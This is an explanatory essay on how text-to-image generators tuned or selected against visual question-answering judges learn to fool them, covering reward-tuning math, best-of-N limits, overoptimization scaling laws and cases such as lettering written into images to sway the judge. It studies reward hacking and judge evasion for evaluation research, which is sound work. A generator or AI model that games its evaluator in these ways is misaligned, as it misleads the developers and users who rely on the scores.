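# How visual question-answering judges lose accuracy on images from generators tuned against them

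## How a VQA model grades and rewards generated images

A text-to-image generator turns a written description (the prompt) into a picture. Generators often produce convincing pictures that don't match the prompt, such as four pigs when the prompt asked for three, or the right colour on the wrong object. Having people check every image is slow and expensive, so developers often use a visual question-answering (VQA) model, which takes an image and a question about it and returns an answer. A VQA judge is a vision-language model, one that takes in both pictures and text, that answers such questions to decide whether an image matches its prompt.

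Developers use VQA judges to grade finished generators on benchmarks and to train generators, with the judge's score as the reward, the number that training is meant to raise. Training on a judge's score can make that judge less reliable for grading, because the generator may shift towards images that the judge passes and people reject. An error rate measured on ordinary images may then no longer hold for that generator's images.

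A detector judge grades images with an object detector instead of a VQA model. It finds the objects in an image, then checks their counts, colours and positions by fixed rules. GenEval, a widely used benchmark of 553 short prompts, grades images this way. Some of the best-known training runs used GenEval's detector judge as their reward, so their results may or may not carry over to VQA judges.

### From a prompt and an image to a score

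The simplest method asks one question. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, put the whole prompt into a fixed template, so that "three pink pigs" becomes: Does this figure show "three pink pigs"? Please answer yes or no. The score is the probability that the model gives to the answer "Yes":

VQAScore = P("Yes" | image, question containing the whole prompt)

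A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word before it writes one, so a metric can read that probability directly. The VQAScore team, writing on AIhub, prefer this to asking a model for a written score, because models tend to give most images similar scores, such as 90, whether or not they match the prompt. *DEPICT* (2026), a newer metric, still uses the original wording of VQAScore's question for the part of its score that covers the prompt as a whole.

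Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TIFA*, had taken the prompt apart instead. In their method a language model lists the elements of the prompt and writes two questions about each, one that a faithful image should answer with "yes" and one whose answer is the element itself. For "A photo of three dogs", the element "three" gives "are there three dogs?" and "how many dogs are there?", the latter with the choices 1 to 4. A text-only model then answers the questions from the prompt alone, and Hu and colleagues drop the questions on which it disagrees with the question writer. (People who checked 1,000 of the surviving questions found 7 unreasonable.) The VQA model answers the rest from the image, and the score is the share it answers as the prompt requires:

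TIFA = (questions answered correctly) / (all questions)

Splitting a prompt into separate questions can also lose details. For the prompt "someone talks on the phone happily while another person sits angrily", Lin and colleagues found that a later splitting method generated the question "is there another person?", which doesn't check who is happy and who is angry.

Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, combine the two ideas in a metric named Soft-TIFA. Their benchmark builds its prompts from templates, so the questions can come from templates too, one for each "atom" (an object, an attribute, a count or a relation), and no part of the prompt goes unasked. For each question they keep the probability p of the correct answer and then average, in one of two ways:

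Soft-TIFA AM = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

Soft-TIFA GM = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

The arithmetic mean (AM) estimates how many atoms the image gets right. The geometric mean (GM), which drops sharply if even one value is low, estimates whether the image gets the whole prompt right.

"Three pink pigs" has three atoms. Suppose a generator draws four pink pigs. With questions in the form that the code of Meta's *GenEval2* repository uses, a judge might respond as follows (the probabilities are invented):

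| Question | Correct answer | Its probability | Judge's likeliest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many pigs are in the image? | three | 0.10 | four |
| Are the pigs pink? | Yes | 0.98 | Yes |
| Are there any pigs in the image? | Yes | 0.99 | Yes |

On these questions, TIFA gives 2/3, or 0.67. Soft-TIFA AM gives (0.10 + 0.98 + 0.99) / 3 = 0.69, and Soft-TIFA GM gives the cube root of 0.10 × 0.98 × 0.99, which is 0.46. VQAScore uses a different question, so it can't be calculated from the table, and we assume a value of 0.40. Turning any of these scores into a pass or fail requires choosing a threshold. At 0.5, the four-pig image passes on TIFA and Soft-TIFA AM but fails on Soft-TIFA GM and VQAScore.

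The choice of formula matters more when the score is used as a reward. Suppose the generator changes the picture and the probability of "three" rises from 0.10 to 0.40, while "four" remains the most likely answer. TIFA does not change, but Soft-TIFA AM rises to 0.79 and Soft-TIFA GM to 0.73. The soft scores therefore reward the generator for making the judge less certain of the true count, even if the picture still shows four pigs.

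### Reward tuning and best-of-N

Reward tuning further trains a generator to raise the score that an automatic judge gives its images. We call the generator the base generator before this training and the tuned generator after it. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that later work builds on. The generator makes a group of images for one prompt, each from different random noise. The judge scores each image, and the training program subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four images score 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, the results are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The program then adjusts the generator's weights to make the first image more likely and the last less likely, and repeats the process with new images.

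Generators of this kind start from noise and remove it over a series of steps, normally with no randomness after the start. Liu and colleagues add a little randomness to every step, so each step is a draw from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred on the model's prediction. The probability of the steps that led to a given image then has a simple formula, and training can raise or lower that probability to make the image more or less likely. The judge's score is the only information the update uses about whether the picture was right.

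Left alone, this loop can carry the generator a long way from where it began. The usual restraint is a KL penalty, which Ping, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-DPPO*, write into the goal of training. The generator should maximise the average of

reward − β × KL(tuned generator ‖ base generator)

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when the two are identical. For Gaussian steps of equal spread, it equals the squared distance between the two generators' predictions divided by twice the variance, and the program sums this over the steps. The number β sets how heavily drift is penalized. Ping and colleagues say the penalty discourages reward hacking (a rising reward that does not reflect what the designers wanted) and helps the generator keep its earlier abilities. Most such methods also clip each update, which limits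 how far the generator moves from its own previous version. Many small clipped updates can still add up to a large change, and only the KL penalty compares the generator with the base generator.

*Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching* (2025) leaves the drift penalty out of most of its experiments because it slows training, but keeps it when the reward is GenEval, where performance was worse without it. Liu and colleagues report that a well-chosen penalty let them match the reward of a run without one while preserving image quality, though training took longer. Their best-known result, a rise from 63% to 95% on GenEval for the generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, came from tuning on a detector judge. If the prompt asks for three pigs and the detector correctly counts four, the image gets a reward of 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. The penalty depends on the amount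 of drift and not on correctness, so it is the same whether the new images are better or only score better.

Best-of-N applies the same pressure without any training. The generator draws N images for a prompt, a scoring model (the picker) rates them, and the user sees only the top one. This makes rare high scores common in what users see. If only one draw in 50 reaches a given score, about 64% of batches of 50 will contain at least one image that does, since 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64. The picker selects a high-scoring image just as readily when the score is a mistake.

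*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) uses the same reward model to pick images from two fast generators and to train two others. When it picked from 50 images per prompt made by the generator SD-Turbo, it reached 64.5% on GenEval, compared with 62.4% for the next-best picker. Best-of-N selection can return only images that the base generator already makes occasionally, and it requires generating N images every time. Reward tuning needs extra compute only once, during training, and over many rounds it can make the generator often produce a kind of image that the base version would almost never have made.

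### Judges as rewards in recent generators

By late 2026, large companies were tuning their generators directly on the scores of vision-language judges. In the simplest design, *Lens* (2026) gives GPT-4.1-mini the prompt, the image and one criterion at a time, and the model returns 1 if the image satisfies the criterion and 0 if it fails. This is very close to using TIFA as a reward.

*WeLM-Image* (2026), from Tencent's WeChat Vision group, describes four separate vision-language rewards, for prompt match, aesthetics, text rendering and visual naturalness. For the prompt-match reward, a program breaks each training prompt into a list of small checkable criteria, such as object counts, attributes, spatial relations and negation, before any images are generated. The same list is used for every image made from that prompt. The judge sees all the images in a group together and returns a decision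 with supporting evidence for each criterion and each image, and the training program combines these decisions, weighted by importance. Tencent groups the images to make fine differences easier to tell apart and to reduce variation between separate calls to the judge. Grouping also means that an image's score can depend on the others in its group, so an error rate measured one image at a time may not apply to the judge during training.

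NVIDIA's design in *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) scores each image alone. One call to a fixed judge returns marks from 0 to 10 for up to six aspects of prompt match, plus a mark for technical quality. The reward is

R = 0.7 × alignment + 0.3 × quality

where alignment is a weighted average of the aspects that apply to the prompt, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Subjects and counts carry a weight of 0.35 and attributes 0.25. A very low mark on one aspect also caps the alignment score, to stop good marks elsewhere from hiding a serious failure; for subjects and counts, a mark of 3 or less caps it at 0.35.

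In the example of the four pink pigs, suppose the judge gives 3 for count, 10 for colour and 9 for quality. The weighted average would be 0.59, but the cap cuts it to 0.35, so the reward is 0.7 × 0.35 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.515. If the judge miscounts and gives 10 for count, the same picture earns 0.97. Because the cap lowers the reward when the judge catches a wrong count, it also increases how much the generator gains when the judge misses one.

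NVIDIA's training program generated 32 images for each of 48 prompts in every round and ran for 200 rounds, so the judge scored more than 300,000 images during training. The program discarded any prompt whose 32 images differed by less than 2 points in alignment, because the generator learns little from nearly equal scores. It clipped the updates and used no explicit KL penalty.

NVIDIA began tuning the generator with rewards from a vision-language model once repeated sampling regularly produced good candidates, aiming to make a single sample as good as the best of many. The full system also uses best-of-N selection, in which a second vision-language model compares up to four images from the tuned generator and keeps the strongest. NVIDIA reports that the Soft-TIFA GM score on GenEval 2, which also relies on a vision-language model for grading, rose from 31.71 for the tuned generator alone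 to 52.56 for the full system. Planning and other aids contributed to that gain along with selection, and the report does not separate their effects.

### Four measures of a judge's accuracy

Checking whether a judge is right requires human verdicts. An image counts as correct if people say it matches its prompt, and as wrong if they say it does not. Three of the measures below require only counts of how the judge's verdicts compare with these labels.

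The true-pass rate is the share of correct images that the judge passes, and the false-pass rate is the share of wrong images it passes. Agreement is the share of all images on which the judge and people give the same verdict. The table shows all three measures for 1,000 images from a base generator and for two invented outcomes for 1,000 images from the tuned one.

| | Correct, passed | Correct, failed | Wrong, passed | Wrong, failed | True-pass rate | False-pass rate | Agreement |
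|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base generator | 300 | 100 | 60 | 540 | 75% | 10% | 84% |
| Tuned, outcome A | 600 | 200 | 20 | 180 | 75% | 10% | 78% |
| Tuned, outcome B | 760 | 40 | 100 | 100 | 95% | 50% | 86% |

In outcome A the judge is exactly as good as before. It still passes three correct images in four and one wrong image in ten. Agreement falls by six points anyway, because the generator improved. The share of correct images went from 40% to 80%, and this particular judge makes more of its mistakes on correct images. The arithmetic is general:

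agreement = s × (true-pass rate) + (1 − s) × (1 − false-pass rate)

where s is the share of correct images. Whenever the two bracketed rates differ from each other, a change in s alone moves agreement. A fall in agreement after tuning is therefore no proof that the judge got worse.

Outcome B is more worrying. The judge now passes half of all wrong images, five times the earlier rate, yet agreement goes up, so anyone tracking agreement alone would conclude that the judge had improved. The benchmark score, which is the share of images the judge passes, would be 86%, while people accept 80%.

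The fourth measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is computed from the judge's scores and needs no threshold. It is the probability that the judge scores a random correct image above a random wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means the judge ranks images no better than chance, and 1 means it scores every correct image above every wrong one. Kamath and colleagues use it to compare VQAScore, TIFA and Soft-TIFA with human labels. When the judge gives only pass or fail, AUROC equals (1 + true-pass rate − false-pass rate) / 2, which does not depend on the share of correct images. It is 0.825 for the base generator and for outcome A, and 0.725 for outcome B.

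AUROC depends only on the order of the judge's scores. If tuning raised every image's score by 0.2, AUROC would stay the same, but many more wrong images would pass a threshold fixed in advance. Both AUROC and the false-pass rate also depend on which wrong images the generator produces. When the prompt asks for a different number of pigs, a picture of four pigs is harder to reject than a picture of a bus, so a generator that stops drawing buses makes the remaining wrong images harder to judge on average.

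## Why optimizing against a judge finds its errors

A wrong image that the judge passes gets the same reward as a correct one. Tuning on that reward makes both more common and makes images that the judge rejects less common. The generator usually improves, because most of the rejected images are wrong, but the judge misses a growing share of the remaining mistakes.

### The reweighting formula

The usual goal of tuning, to maximise the average of reward − β × KL(tuned generator ‖ base generator), has exactly one best solution. For each prompt it is

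tuned(x) = base(x) × exp(r(x) / β) / Z

where base(x) and tuned(x) are the probabilities that the two generators draw image x, r(x) is the judge's score, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, build a training method on this formula. The paper *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) contains a short proof for β = 1, and the same steps work for any β. Moving the reward inside the logarithm of the KL term turns the goal into

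β log Z − β × KL(tuned ‖ base × exp(r / β) / Z)

Z does not depend on the tuned generator and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best generator is the one that makes the divergence zero.

An earlier paper on language models, *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), treats the formula as a case of Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. For an image generator, the evidence is the judge's approval, which doesn't guarantee that the picture is correct.

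Real training only approximates this solution, so the formula is best taken as a guide to the direction of change. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that the step-by-step penalty used in practice can penalize a change in how the generator draws even when the finished images stay the same. *Adjoint Matching* (2024) proves that simply adding a KL term to this kind of generator biases the resulting distribution in a way that depends on the starting noise.

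### A worked example

Suppose half of the base generator's images are correct, 45% are plainly wrong and 5% are misleading, meaning wrong in a way the judge usually misses. The judge passes 95% of the correct images, 5% of the plainly wrong ones and 95% of the misleading ones, and always gives the same verdict on the same image. The reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, so tuning raises the probability of every passed image relative to every failed one by a factor of exp(1/β), which is about 10 when β = 0.43.

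| | Base generator | Passed images weighted 10× | Passed images weighted 100× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct images | 50% | 80.9% | 86.5% |
| Plainly wrong images | 45% | 11.0% | 4.9% |
| Misleading images | 5% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| True-pass rate | 95% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| False-pass rate | 14% | 61.9% | 94.2% |
| Agreement | 90.5% | 87.7% | 87.2% |
| AUROC of the pass/fail verdict | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.53 |

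At first, the judge passes 14 wrong images for every 86 it rejects. Giving passed images ten times the weight changes this ratio to 140 to 86, which is a false-pass rate of 62%. The rate rises mostly because the mistakes the judge catches become rarer. Out of every 100 images, the number of wrong images rejected falls from 43 to 7, while the number passed rises from 7 to 12.

The generator has improved, since people now accept 81% of its images, up from 50%. But the judge passes 92% of them, so it overstates the share of correct images by 11 points, up from 4.5 points before tuning.

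Agreement changes by less than three points because two effects oppose each other. The larger share of correct images would have raised it to 93.3% if the judge's two pass rates had stayed the same, but the higher false-pass rate lowered it. A developer who saw only the net change might attribute it to noise.

The last column shows the effect of repeating the tuning. Some methods regularly replace the reference generator in the KL term with a recent version of the generator in training. Zhu and colleagues show that, if each round reached its ideal solution, K rounds would multiply the base probabilities by exp(K × r / β), so two tenfold rounds would equal one hundredfold round. In the example, the second round raises the share of correct images by less than six percentage points and the false-pass rate from 62% to 94%. To limit this, Zhu and colleagues add another penalty that keeps the generator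 close to the original base version. Without such a penalty, as in NVIDIA's run, nothing in the objective fixes the factor by which the base probabilities are multiplied.

### Best-of-N and the ceiling on its gains

A picker that only passes or fails images returns a passed image whenever at least one of the N draws passes. It weights all passed images equally and all failed images equally. In the example, where the judge passes 54.5% of base images, a passed image gets about 8 times the weight of a failed one with three draws, and about 19 times with four. With four draws, 84% of the returned images are correct and the false-pass rate is 75%, if the same judge picks and grades the images.

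Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026), in *Is It the Agent or the Retry?*, analyse a close relative of best-of-N. Their program draws images one at a time and returns the first that a verifier accepts. If none of R attempts passes, it returns the highest-scoring reject. For one prompt, let q be the share of correct images, τ₁ the true-pass rate and τ₀ the false-pass rate. A single attempt passes with probability s = qτ₁ + (1 − q)τ₀. Proposition 1 gives the chance that the returned image is correct:

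(qτ₁ / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^R) + (1 − s)^R × c

where c is the accuracy of the highest-scoring reject. As R grows, the second term vanishes and the result settles at

odds of a correct image = q / (1 − q) × τ₁ / τ₀

In the worked example, the odds are 1 × 0.95 / 0.14, or 6.8 to 1, a probability of 87.2%. Tuning on the same pass/fail verdicts has the same ceiling, because it weights all passed images equally and so can't change the mix among them.

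Proposition 1 limits the generator's gains. It treats the judge's error rates as fixed at their values on ordinary draws, so it does not show that selection worsens them, but that result follows from the same set-up. With unlimited attempts, every returned image has passed the judge, so the false-pass rate among returned images is 100% and the verdict can no longer separate right images from wrong ones. A developer therefore has to recalibrate the judge on selected images before grading them. The two error rates also do not carry over from one generator to another. Xu and colleagues measured different rates for a base generator and its tuned version, though their labels came from GenEval's detector judge, not from people.

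With the rates estimated for each prompt, the formula matched the measured accuracy within 0.007 for four generators and two verifiers at every budget up to four or five attempts. Selection helped much more when the ratio τ₁ / τ₀ was higher. On images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the ratio was about 18 for a small verifier specialised in checking generated images and 2.4 for the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Allowing up to four attempts raised the GenEval score from 0.678 to 0.799 with the specialised verifier and to 0.731 with Qwen.

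The same limit applies to programs that write code. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that drawing more solutions cannot lower the probability that a unit test accepts a wrong one, so that probability limits accuracy no matter how much computing is used.

### Three effects on the generator's output

The example combines two changes that a developer would want to tell apart, and it leaves out a third.

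The base generator already makes some wrong images that the judge passes. Optimizing against the judge makes these a larger share of the wrong images, which raises the false-pass rate. Both best-of-N and reward tuning can have this effect.

The tuned generator may produce kinds of pictures that the base version almost never made, and nobody has measured the judge's accuracy on them. Best-of-N rarely causes this, because choosing among N draws multiplies the probability of any kind of image by at most N. With 50 draws, a one-in-a-million kind of picture reaches users at most once in 20,000 times. Under the reweighting formula with β = 0.05, a reward of 1 gives an image almost 500 million times more weight than a reward of 0, which is enough to make a very rare kind common if few other images score as high. Tuning also changes weights that the generator uses for every prompt, so a trick it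 learns on one prompt can appear on others.

Both methods can also change the share of correct images. If correct images replace the same proportion of each kind of wrong image, only agreement changes, as in outcome A of the earlier table.

New kinds of image are the hardest to plan for because labels on the base generator's images contain little information about them. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that strong optimization pushes a model towards outputs that the evaluator's training data barely covered, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score.

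### When more optimization makes the generator worse

With pass/fail rewards, the share of correct images in the example only rises as β falls, but with graded scores it can rise and then fall. Suppose the judge gives misleading images 1.0, correct images 0.9 and plainly wrong ones 0.1, perhaps because the misleading images exaggerate the features that raise its scores. The reweighting formula then gives 85% correct images at β = 0.2, 79% at β = 0.1 and 33% at β = 0.033, which is below the base generator's 50%, even though the average reward rises throughout. Best-of-N with graded scores behaves the same way. Iyengar (2026) proves in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that as N grows, accuracy approaches the share of correct answers among those with the highest scores.

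The best-known measurements of such a rise and fall come from language models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human labels by letting a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score, which first rose and later fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, they fitted

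best-of-N: gold score gained = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score gained = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a / (2b). Gao and colleagues chose the curve's form from runs with N up to 1,000 and confirmed it with N up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so optimizing against them did less harm.

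Gao and colleagues distinguish two reasons why the proxy and gold scores diverge. The first is noise. If the proxy score equals the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise, each extra point of proxy score brings a fixed fraction of a point of true value (half a point, if the true value and the noise have equal variance). Such noise reduces the gains in true value but never makes it fall. The second reason, to which they attribute most of the actual decline, is that some answers are unlike those the proxy was trained on. For a visual question-answering judge, these correspond to new kinds of image.

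In their experiments, the KL penalty helped less than its wide use suggests. The gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, with or without the penalty, so the penalty worked much like stopping training early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

Later work found the same general pattern elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the reinforcement-learning curve to methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimization a proxy can support. They derive that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

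√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimization risks exploiting the proxy's mistakes. In their experiments M ran from 600 to 300,000, and √log M fitted the peak gains closely for both best-of-N and exponential reweighting. Taken at face value, that 500-fold increase in data raises the attainable gain by only about 40%.

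Both experiments used text, with a larger model in place of people. A VQA judge is often a general-purpose model that never trained on comparisons of generated images, so M has no obvious counterpart. The laws make a rise and fall plausible for image generators, but they can't predict where the peak lies.

### Training on scores and training on gradients

Policy-gradient methods, including the Flow-GRPO procedure described earlier, need only scores from the judge, not access to its weights, so the judge can be an object detector or a commercial model accessed through an API. These methods can reinforce a mistake only after the generator has produced an image containing it.

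A developer who has the judge's weights can train the generator on the judge's gradients, which measure how a small change to each pixel would alter the score. The training program calculates these gradients and passes them back through the generator. They show which changes would raise the score, even if no sampled image has yet fooled the judge. Attackers use the same calculation to make adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a network misreads them. Training on gradients should therefore find some errors sooner than sampling, including errors too rare for sampling to find. Both methods have the same ideal solution if they use the same reward and penalty, so they differ in which errors they reach before training stops.

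Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use gradients of this kind in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*. After 400 steps of tuning only on CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption, the CLIP score had risen 7.3%, while scores from two models of human preference had fallen 2.8% and 4.4%. This is only indirect evidence about VQA judges, because CLIP doesn't answer questions and no people judged the images in that comparison. Zhu and colleagues note that following gradients through a large vision-language judge takes prohibitive computing resources, and recent generators tuned on such judges mostly learn from scores alone.

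### When the argument fails

The worked example assumes that the judge makes the same mistake each time it sees the same image. If its errors were instead random on each query, and every wrong image had the same 14% chance of passing, tuning with β = 0.43 would raise the share of correct images to about 87%. The false-pass rate on new queries would stay at 14%, because no wrong image would be more likely to pass than another. Best-of-N would select some wrong images that scored well by chance, but a second query would reject most of them.

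A VQA judge that scores an image by the probability of "Yes" gives nearly the same score to the same image every time, so its errors are unlikely to be purely random. Text judges also repeat their errors, and different judges often make the same ones. Iyengar found that a third of wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. Repeating a query reduces only the random errors. If each query in the example passed misleading images with probability 0.95 and plainly wrong ones with probability 0.05, a majority vote over three queries would cut the false-pass rate from 14% to 10.6%. More queries could not bring it below 10%, because misleading images make up a tenth of the wrong ones and would almost always pass the vote.

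Some of the judge's errors repeat without forming a pattern. The plainly wrong images it passes may have nothing in common, and a generator can't learn to produce more of them if it can't distinguish them from the rest. If tuning could only make whole kinds of image more or less common, the false-pass rate in the example would reach 47% instead of 62%. Best-of-N picks individual images, so it exploits isolated errors as readily as systematic ones.

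Misleading images may also be too rare for training to find. Zhu and colleagues observe that when the base generator seldom produces a behaviour, good or bad, the reward provides little training signal for it. They sample 24 images per prompt. If 5% of images are misleading, 71% of these groups contain at least one, but if only one image in 100,000 is misleading, about one group in 4,000 does. Training is more likely to find such images if it runs for a long time or follows the judge's gradients.

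Finally, correct images may be easier for the generator to learn than images that fool the judge. Both earn the same reward, so which kind becomes more common depends on how often the generator made each at the start and how hard each is to draw. A red cube is probably easier to draw than something else that the judge mistakes for one, but for the prompt "seven birds", a crowded flock that the judge counts as seven may be easier to draw than exactly seven birds.

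## Reported cases of images that fool the judge

### Text in place of objects

In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) tuned the generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 on prompts for a given number of animals. In one resulting image, the generator drew eight turtles instead of six and wrote "sixx ttutttas" above them.

The reward came from two models. LLaVA, an early open vision-language model, wrote a short description of the image. BERTScore, a measure of how close two texts are in meaning, then compared the description with the prompt. Black and colleagues used its recall version, which finds the closest match in the description for each word of the prompt and averages the similarities:

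recall = (sum of each prompt word's best similarity) / (number of prompt words)

Suppose the prompt is "six turtles" and LLaVA's description is "a group of turtles". "Turtles" has a perfect match, with a similarity of 1, but the best match for "six" might reach only 0.6, which gives a recall of 0.8 (the numbers are invented). If the word "six" appears anywhere in the description, the score rises to nearly 1. Extra words barely lower the score.

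Lettering could therefore raise the reward in two ways. LLaVA might take the writing as evidence of the count and mistakenly report six turtles. Or it might correctly describe some turtles under the words "six turtles", and the error would then come from comparing that description with the prompt. Black and colleagues favour the first explanation. They call the lettering a typographic attack, in which words written in an image mislead a model about what the image shows. They don't report LLaVA's descriptions of the turtle pictures, or what it wrote when the lettering was removed, so the second explanation remains open. A VQA judge that answers "How many turtles are in the image?" is exposed only to the first problem.

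The picture shows that tuning on a vision-language model's output can lead a generator to write the answer instead of drawing it, but not how often this happens. Black and colleagues don't give the share of tuned images that contained lettering, and researchers tend to print their clearest examples. Measuring how much more common tuning made the lettering would also require the same count on images from the base generator. Stable Diffusion probably didn't often add captions to its turtle images before tuning, but that is a guess. For the paper's other example images, Black and colleagues used the last version of each generator before its output began to deteriorate, which they judged by eye, so those images are weak evidence of how common such failures become later in training.

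*Test-time scaling of diffusions with flow maps* (2025) reports a more recent case, which involves a real yes/no question. The prompt was for an analog clock showing exactly 4:45, and the reward came from a vision-language model's answer to "Is the analog clock showing 4:45?" The program searched for a high-scoring image during generation and arrived at a clock with "4:45" written on its face and the hands in the wrong position. The correct answer was no, so the judge itself was wrong. Because nobody had tuned the generator, the case is closer to best-of-N than to reward tuning. A short search found no report from 2025 or 2026 of a generator learning to do this through reward tuning on a VQA judge, though one may well exist.

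The researchers tried two remedies for the clock problem. The first was a longer question that explicitly ruled out cheating. The second was to split the question into several simpler ones and add up the answers. This needed more calls to the model but was more robust, probably because the text "4:45" seems to answer the original question but not a question about where the minute hand points.

Neither case includes the same picture without the writing as a control. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2026) pairs 1,162 photographs of objects next to sticky notes, each bearing an unrelated handwritten word, with copies in which the writing is covered. The models had to choose which of two things each picture showed. For a clock beside a note reading "taxi", for example, the choices were a clock and a taxi. The two versions differ only in the writing, so the writing must cause any fall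 in accuracy between them.

Every question-answering model tested did worse when the word was visible. Two of the smaller LLaVA models lost about 40 percentage points, while GPT-4o lost less than three. Larger models generally lost less, though a version of Llama 3.2 with 90 billion parameters lost more than a LLaVA model with 34 billion. All the LLaVA models used the same image encoder, the part that turns pixels into a form the language model can use. That encoder is very easily misled by writing when tested alone, yet the largest LLaVA lost only 14 points, which suggests that a stronger language model can partly make up for a weak encoder. In a preliminary test, switching to a more resistant encoder brought no clear gain.

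These results make the typographic explanation of the turtles more credible, since LLaVA models are among the most easily misled. They are less informative about the best judges of late 2026, because the strongest models tested were GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the task was to name an object, not count several. Westerhoff and colleagues also chose the words without targeting any particular model's weaknesses. A generator in training can try lettering in many sizes and positions and repeat whatever raises the score, so it might find writing that misleads a judge more often than an ordinary sticky note does.

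### Forbidden objects and the pull towards "yes"

In *Flash-BoN*, Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) gave a generator the prompt "a plate without a banana but with two apples" and had several pickers each choose an image. They then scored all the chosen images with ImageReward, one of the pickers. ImageReward gave by far the highest score to its own pick, which contained a banana.

ImageReward is a preference model, trained on people's choices between images to give each image one score. It doesn't answer questions, so it is not a VQA judge. It may have selected this picture because it rewards the presence of things named in the prompt and gives little weight to "without". It may also have scored the picture highly for its look. Rawal and colleagues observed that the images it selects tend towards a narrow style whatever the prompt. One picture isn't enough to tell which explanation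 is right, but scoring it again with "without" changed to "with" would help. If the score hardly moved, the word probably had little or no effect on it.

As with the clock, no tuning took place. The generator drew the banana on its own, and the picker selected it. Rawal and colleagues also show examples of the opposite error, in which a model used as both picker and evaluator rejected valid images.

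A VQA judge could catch the banana with the question "Is there a banana?" and the expected answer "no". The older question-based metrics almost never include such questions. In *What makes a good metric?*, Ross, Hall and colleagues (2024) examined the questions that a language model wrote for TIFA and two similar metrics, VPEval and DSG. Across two sets of prompts, the expected answer was "yes" for 97% to 100% of the yes/no questions. The first option was correct in about 90% of the multiple-choice questions. Ross and colleagues point out that a program that always answered "yes" would get a high score without using any image.

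This matters more if VQA models favour "yes". Ross and colleagues cite earlier research showing that they do, and that they also favour the first option, but did not measure either tendency themselves. When they paired each set of questions with a random image, scores fell sharply, so the VQA model was not answering "yes" regardless of the image. But a language model given no image scored only slightly lower than the VQA model did with the correct image, so many of the questions evidently had answers that a model could guess. The VQA model in these tests was BLIP-2, from 2023, and newer judges may guess less.

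A generator can exploit a judge's bias toward answering "yes" only if the bias affects some images more than others. If the judge answered "yes" to every image, all images would earn the same reward and the generator would have nothing to learn from. But the bias may, for instance, decide the answer when a picture is unclear and have no effect when an object is plainly missing. Tuning would then favour unclear pictures over plainly wrong ones.

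Ross and colleagues suggest writing questions whose correct answer is "no". Tencent's checklist for WeLM-Image includes negation as a criterion, which partly covers this.

### Ambiguous and merged objects

Suppose a prompt asks for three pigs and the generator draws a huddle in which two of the bodies merge. One viewer might count three pigs and another four. A judge that leans towards "yes" would probably pass the image if asked whether it shows three. The generator would then earn its reward without drawing a clear number of pigs.

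A generator could plausibly fool a judge with images whose contents are ambiguous, but no clear published example turned up. The nearest evidence is in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which describes unrealistic artifacts that score well under several kinds of reward. However, an artifact can make an image look wrong without making its contents ambiguous, as when a hand has six fingers but is still clearly a hand.

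Merged objects are also hard for people to label. If labelers disagree about the number of pigs in an image, whether the judge made a mistake depends on how the researchers settle the disagreement. A study that drops disputed images could remove the kind of image that tuning has made more common.

Tuning can also change the style of a generator's images along with their accuracy. When Black and colleagues used the LLaVA reward for prompts about animals riding bikes, playing chess or washing dishes, the images came to match the prompts much better, and nearly all of them became more like cartoons or artwork. The researchers suggest that animals doing human activities may appear mostly as cartoons in the generator's original training data, or that simple cartoons may be easier for LLaVA to recognise. They did not test which is right. These images were not mistakes, but a judge whose error rate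 was measured on realistic pictures may perform differently on cartoons.

The same experiment shows how tuning can produce images that the base generator never managed. Before training, all of its attempts at "a dolphin riding a bike" failed, so that prompt alone would have given it no successes to learn from. It improved by learning from other prompts, and a trick such as writing the answer on the image could spread between prompts in the same way.

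### Wrong counts and relations

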